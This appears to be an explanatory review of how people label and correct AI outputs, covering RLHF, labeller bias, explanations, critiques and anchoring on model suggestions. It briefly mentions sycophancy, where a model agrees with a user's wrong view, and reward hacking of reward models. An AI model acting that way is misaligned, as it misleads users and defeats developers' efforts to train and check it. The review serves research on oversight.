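# Human labelling and correction of AI outputs: explainability, accuracy and biased feedback

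## How do people label and correct AI outputs, and how can their labels go wrong?

Human labelling of AI outputs means having people judge, compare, rate or rewrite what an AI system produces, so that its developers can train the system on the results. It matters most for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. To train it further, developers need some measure of a good answer, and because nobody can write that measure as a formula for most tasks, they ask people. The best-known way to use their feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

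Labellers are the people who label and correct AI outputs. A correction is a change that a labeller makes to an output, a label or a stated reason. Some of labellers' mistakes cancel out when enough people label the same item, but others remain however many labels are added, and a model trained on those labels learns the mistakes.

### One answer, five kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks a model what a $100 coat costs after a shop cuts the price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. In the model's first line of working, the price falls by $20 to $80. In its second, the price rises by 20%, which it gives as $20, back to $100. The second line is wrong because 20% of $80 is $16, so the coat costs $96.

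The simplest way to label a faulty answer is to mark the whole answer wrong, but this doesn't show where the error is. In the training recipe that Lambert describes for such labels, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer gets the same label, so a correct first line is marked wrong along with a faulty second line. Labelling each step separately avoids this but takes more work. Both methods require a question with a right answer, so they don't suit tasks such as writing a wedding speech.

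A comparison avoids that problem. The labeller sees a second answer, say a bare "$96", and picks the better of the two. Researchers favour comparisons partly because they assume that people find them easier than absolute scores, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). But a comparison gives only relative information, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. If the second answer had been "$120", the labeller would have had to choose between two wrong prices. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released over 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five labellers rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and each had to justify their choice in a sentence or two.

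A rating scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 5, and the thumbs-up button in a chatbot is the crudest version. Unlike comparisons, ratings can show that both answers are bad. But one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4, and a low score for factual accuracy doesn't show where the error is, which is a serious problem when the answer is thousands of words long. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of scores in general, and for *HelpSteer3*, a companion dataset, they collected written feedback and edits instead.

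With an edit, the labeller changes "$20" to "$16" and "$100" to "$96". Metz and colleagues define a correction as a change that improves the output, so every good edit shows both that the new version is better than the old one and what a better output looks like. Edits are harder to collect well. In *HelpSteer3*, one group of labellers wrote feedback and another edited the answers to match it. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they personally disliked. Those bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is that deleting text is easier than writing it. An editor also starts from the model's draft, which can lead to anchoring, where a first suggestion influences a later judgement.

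The last option is to comment on the reasoning: "You took 20% of the original price, but the rise applies to $80." This explains the mistake, so in principle the lesson carries over to other price questions. Some paid work combines comments with edits. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, gives a second-hand account of a friend who labelled mathematics for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. He marked the first line where the model's reasoning failed and wrote the corrected step, and the model tried again from there. The model typically needed up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution.

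People seem to run into more problems than they mention in written comments. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compared four sources of criticism for AI-built websites. Written human feedback produced the fewest criticisms and generally the smallest revisions. With a Qwen base model, criticisms inferred from how people used the sites led to 365 added lines of code, compared with 188 for written feedback. This is only a hint, because more code is not necessarily better code.

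Nobody has settled which form of feedback helps a model learn most. Metz and colleagues tested six forms in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving, and several worked well. Descriptions of good behaviour in general often worked better than judgements of particular attempts. However, software generated all the feedback from a known score, so the study did not cover labellers who get bored or misread the instructions.

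### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF mostly runs on comparisons, and it has three steps.

1. **Comparisons.** The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and labellers choose between them.
2. **Reward model.** Developers train another model on those choices to predict a score for any answer. It is usually a language model with a small added part that outputs a single number.
3. **Optimisation.** The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

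Labellers take no part in the last step. The reward model stands in for them, on far more answers than they could ever read.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

P(labeller picks A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the labeller prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95%. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

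Training infers the reward model's scores from labellers' choices. For each comparison, the penalty is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.31 if the model already scores the chosen answer one point higher and 1.31 if it scores that answer one point lower. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where they best match the choices. If 73% of labellers pick answer A, the gap between the two answers' scores settles near 1, whether the other 27% had good reasons or were not paying attention, because the formula includes only which answer they chose.

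Some researchers add a rationality parameter, κ, for how closely choices follow true preferences, so that the probability becomes σ(κ(r_A − r_B)). At κ = 0 the labeller is tossing a coin, and at a very large κ the labeller always picks the higher-scoring answer. Many papers write β for this quantity, which is unfortunate, because β has a different job in the optimisation step. There, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, training maximises

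average score − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. β controls the optimisation strength, and the smaller it is, the further training can move the model from its starting point to reach high scores. Training penalises this distance because the reward model has learned from a limited set of answers and becomes unreliable on answers unlike them.

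### Random error and systematic bias

Labelling mistakes can be random errors, which are independent across people and items, or systematic bias, which leans the same way across people or items. Developers can tell the two apart only by collecting more than one label.

If five labellers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time (31% with exactly three right, 36% with four and 17% with all five). But suppose the five share false beliefs, such as that a 20% cut and a 20% rise cancel out. If these beliefs make them all wrong on the same 30% of items and they get the rest right, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as each labeller. If shared false beliefs affect 15% of items and mistakes on the rest are independent, adding labellers improves the majority's accuracy, but never beyond 85%.

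| Number of labellers | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot on 15% of items, other mistakes independent | Shared blind spot on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 81% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 85% | 70% |

If 90% of labellers would pick the correct $96 answer over the $100 answer, the reward model learns to score it 2.2 higher. If one choice in five is then flipped at random, the share picking $96 drops to 74% and the gap to about 1, but the correct answer still scores higher. If instead 70% of labellers pick the $100 answer because it includes working, the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher. Collecting more comparisons with the same bias makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't correct it.

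Agreement between labellers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Any two of the independent labellers agree on a right/wrong label 58% of the time, while the five with the shared blind spot always agree. The same caution applies to published quality figures. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels per item that agreed most and dropped items where even those were far apart. This filter is a sensible defence against carelessness, and their inspection of early data for *HelpSteer3* suggested that outliers do tend to be mistaken. But when most labellers share a blind spot, the filter can remove the correct label, for example when four labellers accept the $100 coat and the fifth objects.

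The same dataset may also show a systematic difference between two workforces. Scale AI's labellers, who handled general, science and coding questions, mostly gave firm scores near −2 or +2. Labellers at another company, Translated, handled the multilingual questions and gave scores closer to the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their labellers differently, though the multilingual questions could also have been easier. Features of the answers can also bias labellers, who may favour longer answers or reward sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's view even when that view is wrong.

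### Explanation and legibility

A natural remedy is to have the model show its reasons, which could make its output explained, legible, or both. An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, whether or not the output is right. Legibility is how easily a person can tell whether the output is correct by reading it. "Equal percentage changes balance out, so the price is $100" is an explanation, and a reader with the same misconception will accept it. "100 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 96" explains very little, but anyone with a calculator can check it. The model's original two lines are both explanatory and legible, since they give its reasons and put the mistake where a careful reader can find it.

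The effect of an explanation also depends on whether it comes from the model or the labeller. A model's explanation of its output can improve or worsen the label a person gives it. Labellers can also explain their choices, as in the written justifications in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. These explanations are extra training data, but the reason a labeller states may be mistaken or may not be why they made the choice.

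### Who supplies the labels in 2026

Professionals now do much of the work, and AI developers reach them through companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former content marketer on one such project. She and several hundred others wrote sample questions and ideal answers, then listed in detail the criteria that made each answer ideal. A task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

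Buying comparisons is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a small contract, at around $500,000, as six weeks of weekly batches, with the buyer likely to discard more of the early ones. Labellers' working conditions can also be poor. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says a client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Nobody measured how this affected her labels. Rushing surely adds random error, and it may also add bias if hurried labellers take the same shortcuts, such as trusting the answer that sounds more confident.

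Automated feedback has replaced much of the human labelling. Where a program can test an answer, as with much mathematics and code, no labeller needs to mark it right or wrong. Elsewhere, an AI judge can compare answers. In *Lecture 7* of his course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI comparison costs less than one cent, and he says that AI feedback eventually became the default. According to his textbook, AI has largely replaced people in writing example answers. For comparisons, academic studies find AI judges about as good as people, but the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Benchmarks and ground-truth labels still need people. The exact mix of human and AI data behind the latest models is not public.

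Cheaper labels from AI do not remove the problem of shared error. Lambert's lecture repeats a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but low in bias, while AI data is less noisy but more biased. He presents it as folklore, and "low in bias" can only be relative, since his own textbook lists several biases of human labellers. The claim about AI data is easier to believe, because asking one judge five times is a lot like asking five people with the same blind spot. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a model trained on an AI judge's scores inherits the judge's blind spots. Similarly, when an AI judge applies written criteria, one expert's mistake in those criteria affects every answer the judge grades.

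People therefore still decide much of what counts as a good answer, directly or through the judges and criteria they set up. Do explanations and easily checked outputs make their judgements more accurate, and what drawbacks do they have? How does training on biased judgements affect a model, and can developers turn a systematic human bias into useful training signal?

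## Do explanations help people judge AI outputs more accurately?

Many early experiments on this question used a simple form of explanation, highlighting the words in a text that had most influenced a model's prediction. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, tried this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers read film reviews from a set of 1,024 and marked each one as positive or negative. Nine workers labelled each review, and each time the text was randomly shown either plain or with three words highlighted. The study compared two methods of picking the words. LIME deletes words at random and records how the prediction changes, while COVAR picks words that tend to appear in texts the model gives the same label. The workers never saw the model's prediction.

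Labellers were right 78.0% of the time with plain text and took 8.9 seconds per review. LIME's highlights raised accuracy to 81.7% and COVAR's to 84.5%, and COVAR's also cut the time to 6.7 seconds. On a harder task, sorting books into nine categories, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 64.5% with LIME and 65.9% with COVAR. Random highlights did not help on the book task, so highlighting alone does not explain the gain.

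However, the model classified about 87% of film reviews correctly, many more than the unaided labellers did. Any hint about its prediction would have raised their accuracy, even if they had learned nothing about why it made that prediction. Schmidt and Biessmann checked for this by dividing how much information the labels gave about the model's predictions by how much they gave about the correct answers. A ratio above 1 means the labels follow the model more closely than they follow the correct answers. The ratio was 0.71 for plain text, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with COVAR. So COVAR's highlights, which produced the most accurate labels, also did the most to lead people into the model's mistakes.

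In *Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023), eleven volunteers, including four legal experts, decided whether each of 200 Instagram posts was advertising. Seven worked from the caption alone. Eight, including four of those seven, also saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which listed key phrases and gave a sentence or two of reasoning, for example that a discount code suggested a partnership with the brand. With explanations, the share of posts on which everyone agreed rose by 8 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 90.6% to 93.8%.

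That accuracy figure covers only posts openly declared as adverts with a tag such as #ad. The two percentages fit 29 and 30 correct answers out of 32, so the improvement may be a single post. Bertaglia and colleagues had no reliable answers to score against for undisclosed adverts, the study's main focus, so the rise in agreement may only mean that labellers made more of the same mistakes.

Explanations may have led labellers to follow ChatGPT more often. Among the four people who labelled posts both with and without explanations, the majority label matched ChatGPT's prediction on 87% of posts with explanations and 78.5% without, although the share of posts they marked as adverts hardly changed. The researchers had also told ChatGPT to favour "sponsored" when in doubt, and labellers with explanations marked 59.8% of posts as adverts, compared with 54.6% for those without. That instruction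 may have systematically biased the labels towards "sponsored", and the bias would appear as an improvement in the agreement score.

### Who follows a wrong explanation?

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, studied labelling in which the labels go straight back into the model. In active learning, the model picks the items it is least sure about and a person labels them. In this study, 36 labellers guessed from census profiles whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only the profile, 12 also saw the model's prediction, and 12 saw the profile, the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that counted most towards it. Everyone labelled 20 items for a model that had barely started learning and 20 for a model that had learned from 200 correct labels.

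| Stage | What labellers saw | Labellers' accuracy | Agreement with the model | Model's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Profile only | 66.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| Early | Profile and prediction | 62.1% | 58.3% | 64.2% |
| Early | Profile, prediction and explanation | 63.3% | 62.9% | 64.0% |
| Late | Profile only | 54.2% | 47.9% | 80.4% |
| Late | Profile and prediction | 58.8% | 55.8% | 80.8% |
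| Late | Profile, prediction and explanation | 55.0% | 60.0% | 80.3% |

Agreement with the model rises steadily as labellers see more of its output, but their accuracy doesn't. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, explanations helped people who had done well on 20 practice items but harmed those who had done badly, making them more likely to accept wrong predictions. This difference, which doesn't show in the averages, makes sense because noticing that a model has given too much weight to being married takes some knowledge of incomes.

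However, each condition had only 12 people, so the split compares groups of about six, and one or two unusual labellers could account for the difference. Ghai and colleagues also tested three personal traits against several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, and their key results were only just significant (p = 0.03 and p = 0.05). The trained model was no better with explanations, but the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement, because 20 more labels in the late stage changed the model's accuracy by no more than 0.2 points in any condition. The items were also chosen to be hard, and one of the researchers, who knew the data well, matched the census answer on only 75% of them.

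A much larger experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same tendency to side with the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* begins with earlier studies in which explanations had helped. In nearly all of them, the AI system was far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with AI help 75%, and the AI system alone 87%, so involving people only lowered the system's accuracy. These teams didn't beat both the person and the model working alone, as a useful team should.

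Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 per condition completed each of three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, beating both. Adding an explanation gave 88%, not a significant difference, and explanations didn't help significantly on the other two tasks either. Human experts wrote the logic explanations, and expert highlights on the reviews did not help significantly more than automatic ones, so poor explanations can't be the whole problem.

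On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong, and people found most of those mistakes easy to spot unaided. This fits the pattern in the income experiment, where a wrong explanation did less harm to people who could have found the right answer anyway.

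### Better labels, fewer corrected errors

A single accuracy figure combines two abilities, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and explanations can improve one while damaging the other. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 800 right. Because the questions are yes/no, rejecting a wrong answer always gives a correct label. Without explanations, labellers accept 85% of the right answers and reject 45% of the wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers and reject 25% of the wrong ones.

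| Outcome | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 680 | 760 |
| Right answers rejected | 120 | 40 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 110 | 150 |
| Correct labels | 770 (77%) | 810 (81%) |

With the explanations, accuracy rises by four points, but labellers correct 50 of the model's 200 errors instead of 90. Accepting every answer unread would have given 80% accuracy, so the explanations do little more than stop people overruling a model that is usually right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still adopt them. If the labels are for training that same model, however, the 90 errors corrected without explanations are the most useful, because the model learns little from labels that repeat its own answers.

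The advantage in accuracy also disappears if several people label each item. If five labellers judge each answer independently and the majority wins, accuracy is 86% without explanations and 82% with them. Voting removes most of the mistaken rejections, since only a minority of labellers makes them. But when most labellers accept a wrong answer, voting discards the corrections made by the rest, so the majority corrects 41% of the model's errors without explanations and just 10% with them. Real labellers share some blind spots, so they would gain less from voting than these figures suggest. Even so, a developer who tests explanations on single labels could still choose the less accurate option for majority voting.

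In this example, explanations raise people's accuracy by 10 points when the model is right and lower it by 20 points when the model is wrong, so they help overall only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. If a developer reserves human effort for the questions that are hardest for the model, the model's accuracy on those questions may well be lower than that.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

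*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people check the answer. In its main example, a model outputs that a maze has a way through, and a person can't tell whether this is right without solving the maze. If the model draws its route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works whether or not the route reflects how the model reached its answer.

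Even in a maze, a drawn route doesn't always show whether the AI's answer is right. If the line crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them is little help, because the person needs to see the shortest route to each.

Highlighted words usually don't let a reader confirm an AI's answer without reading the rest of the text. Fok and Weld imagine a film review that praises the special effects and the theme, then concludes that the film was terrible. If a model classed the review as positive, highlighting the praise would accurately show why, but it would also make the wrong answer look reasonable. A highlighted sentence can be enough when it states the answer and comes from a trusted source, such as an encyclopaedia entry saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm.

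Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the model's answer, people and the model together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the model's answer and confidence without an explanation had also worked. The split is suspiciously clean, since Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public. The tasks also differed in many other ways.

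A fairer test keeps the task and the model fixed and changes only what people see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at Google DeepMind. The fact-checking model searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual labellers. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers then ran ten versions of the task on low-confidence sentences, with about 72 labellers in each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the model's output.

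Unaided labellers were right on 69.3% of the 280 sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, and no other version produced a significant gain. When the model's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy with the evidence was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% without it. Labellers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided labellers when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out, about as expected from the calculation above for a model with 60% accuracy.

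Jain and colleagues got their best results by using the model's verdict where the model was confident and a majority vote of labellers with evidence where it wasn't. This combination reached 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 89.3% for unaided labellers and 87.7% for the model alone.

In a later round, the evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Labellers from the same pool had become more practised, and their individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%. Seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than working alone. A developer who tested a tool only on new labellers would miss this change.

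A 2026 experiment also suggests that people can resist a persuasive explanation when they have evidence to check it against. In this fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Sixty-four percent opened both every time, and only three people never opened any. Explanations did not make people more likely to over-rely on the model, and participants often used the evidence to identify misleading explanations. Paid labellers with a time limit might be less thorough.

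Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers that the language model DeepSeek R1 had given to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so most could not check the answers themselves. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people rejected can be calculated from the published figures.

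| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% | 60% |

An argument for the answer made people much more willing to accept right answers and somewhat less willing to reject wrong ones, which is a milder form of the same trade-off. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That claim is a little too strong, because the full reasoning led to the same accuracy and lowered the rejection of wrong answers by only about two points. Each rejection figure is also based on about 100 judgements, so the gap between 47% and 53% is about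 six judgements. None of the explanations in the table made these people reliable judges. Even in the best conditions, they were wrong four times in ten on a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

### Critiques

A critique points out faults in an answer instead of defending it, such as by noting that the 20% rise in the coat's price applies to $80. A good critique shows the labeller which line to look at, so they can check it in seconds, which most explanations don't let them do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests showing labellers critiques written by a model, but warns that people may always defer to the AI if it gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

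Researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes a model called CriticGPT. Jain and colleagues call its results mixed, because CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention that a critic which reports more of the real faults also invents more faults.

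Invented faults matter more than they might seem to, because most answers from a good model are right. If a critic reported a fault in 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, then in the same 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, it would find 140 real faults and raise 160 false alarms. A labeller who believed every critique would reject all 300 answers and judge 78% of the 1,000 correctly, which is worse than the 80% they would get by accepting every answer.

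Now suppose the labeller checks each reported fault and is right 85% of the time about whether it is real. Accuracy rises to 89.5%, and the labeller corrects 119 of the 200 errors after examining only 300 answers. The critic's value therefore depends almost entirely on whether the faults it reports are easy to check.

Showing people both sides of the argument has had mixed results outside the exam experiment. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for the two most likely answers. People agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Jain and colleagues showed labellers one complete argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These labellers did no better than unaided ones when the model's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong, and the researchers suspect they may have ignored the arguments.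 A second argument may be most useful to people who can't look anything up, as in the exam experiment, but nobody has tested this directly.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as models improve. If the model is right 95% of the time and the critic is no better than before, the critic reports 35 real faults and 190 false alarms in every 1,000 answers. A labeller would have to dismiss more than five false alarms for each real fault, while still reading every critique carefully.

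## What changes when people review a model's labels instead of writing their own?

The experiments above had answer keys, so researchers could count how many of a model's errors people caught. Everyday labelling has no answer key, because its labels will serve as the correct answers for training or testing a model. Increasingly, a model drafts those labels and people correct the ones they disagree with. Reviewing looks quicker than labelling from scratch, and a person still approves every label. The risk is anchoring, where a labeller accepts a suggestion they would not have chosen alone.

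*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a preregistered study of 410 online workers, who completed over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 tags, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and could give a quote several tags or none. Five people labelled each quote, and a tag normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

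A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw tags that GPT-4 had picked. One group saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another in a list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw them already highlighted on the answer form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested tags that people also chose.

| Labellers who chose the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
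|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

People who were told that the tags came from AI still accepted most of them. Highlighting affected unanimity most and produced the 38% in the bottom row.

Reviewing didn't save time, as labellers took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. The study doesn't show that reviewing is slower, though, because labellers with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. These labellers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They passed simple test questions about as often as the control group, so they hadn't stopped reading. But Schroeder and colleagues had picked test questions on which nearly everyone agreed, and people need suggestions least on such questions.

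### Better scores from the same model

Developers often score a labelling model with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's tags that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If people give a tag to 10 quotes and the model gives it to 20, including 8 of those 10, precision is 40%, recall is 80% and F1 is 0.53.

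GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the control group's labels, and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions in a list. Meta's Llama 3.1 went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The scores rose because the researchers scored each model against labels it had influenced, not because either model had improved.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. A model answers yes/no questions and is right 70% of the time. Labellers working alone are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of each other's and the model's. When they review the model's answers, each labeller accepts a random half without reading them.

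| Measure | Labellers work alone | Labellers accept half the suggestions unread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80% | 75% |
| Agreement between two labellers | 68% | 73% |
| Model's measured accuracy | 62% | 81% |
| Model's true accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The labels get worse, but reviewers agree more with each other and with the model. Those two agreement rates are the figures a developer can see without an answer key. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people reviewed a model's emotion labels for 40 texts and agreed with each other, and with the model, 70–80% of the time. The researchers called this encouraging. They also tried having people label without the model's answers, but went back to reviewing for another 160 texts. If reviewers have all seen the same suggestions, their agreement can't show whether those suggestions were good.

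Anchoring can also change what a dataset seems to show. The control group applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. When reviewers saw GPT-4's suggestions in a list, they applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common. A health department could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels about why people chose to be vaccinated. If a developer trained a new model on the second set, the model would learn GPT-4's reading of the tag as though people had supplied it.

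None of this proves that the suggestions made the labels worse. The tags are a matter of interpretation, and the control labels are only the majority view of five crowdworkers. GPT-4's labels also matched Llama's (an F1 of 0.62) more closely than either model's matched those of unaided people. Perhaps both models apply the tags in a way that people don't, or perhaps people with 20 tags to consider overlook some that apply. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

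### Tasks with a right answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports, a task with right and wrong answers. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and the workers judged whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written these suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on such tables. They scored the last seven of ten tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

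Labellers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules about which emissions count. Reviewing worked best on obvious slips and worst on misunderstandings, which a model is likely to repeat across a whole dataset. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, in which people's errors were more systematic when they corrected automatic labels and more random when they labelled without them.

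Anchoring may not be the main reason for the 31%. On another table the suggested figure was right, but only 21% of labellers accepted it, and seeing why it was right took technical knowledge. These labellers were confused rather than deferring to the model. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much harm the suggestions did.

In the study, labellers rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, when the form required them to type in the correct figure after each rejection. Overall accuracy barely changed (68% with the requirement, 66% without). A bonus for the most accurate labellers made no clear difference.

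People who disliked AI and automation missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues therefore suggest measuring labellers' attitudes. However, suspicion helped because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected all seven without reading them would have scored 57%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could easily lower accuracy, as in the earlier calculation about accepting and rejecting answers.

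There is less evidence about experts. Schroeder and colleagues tested only crowdworkers, and they think people with specialist knowledge or ties to the community might resist suggestions better. But they cite a 2024 experiment by Choi and colleagues in which analysts drew up different lists of topics depending on whether they had seen a language model's list. So practice in analysing text doesn't seem to be enough to prevent anchoring.

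### Mistakes that models find in human labels

People who label without a model's help also make many mistakes, and a model can find some of them. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe a case at the language-learning company Duolingo, which needs to match practice sentences to its cartoon characters so that, for example, a child doesn't talk about her grandchildren. Language experts had labelled about 195,000 short texts for attributes such as "parent", "elderly" and "vegetarian". The team then relabelled a sample of about 3,000 texts per attribute (about 2,400 for some), using more detailed guidelines.

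The attributes the experts had originally marked were nearly always correct when measured against the new labels, with precision above 90% for eight of the nine. But recall was often only around 50%, meaning the experts had missed about half the cases. The model caught some of these, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which belonged under "vegetarian".

People easily miss rare attributes when they search thousands of sentences, and a list of suggestions helps remind them. The same may have happened in the New York experiment, so some of the 15 extra quotes about "data" may have been correct additions. But the 50% figure probably exaggerates the problem. Gao and colleagues deliberately chose more texts on which the model and the old labels disagreed. They had also changed the guidelines since the first labelling, so some of the "missed" cases were not mistakes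 under the old rules. Only one person per language did the relabelling, and a senior expert checked some of it. The model also made mistakes, such as taking any mention of a mother as a sign that the speaker was a parent.

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents "label-in-a-haystack", a method for correcting human labels with a language model. The model is given a set of labelled examples and asked to label a text that is already among them, so it could simply copy the human label. If it gives a different label, the method flags the human label as a likely error and offers the model's label as a correction. Seeing the human label anchors the model towards agreement, so the method is meant to overrule people only when the model strongly favours another label.

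The researchers asked six colleagues to compare the corrections with the original labels. For emotions in tweets, the colleagues preferred GPT-4o's corrections 31 times and the original labels 8 times. On a second dataset, they preferred the corrections 25 to 1. The filter seems to matter, since GPT-4's ordinary predictions on the tweets did no better than the human labels (28 to 32). But six male student researchers are a narrow panel for judging emotions, and they thought 12 of the 39 labels GPT-4o had flagged were reasonable. Chochlakis et al. sensibly suggest showing a flagged text to the labeller again instead of always accepting the correction.

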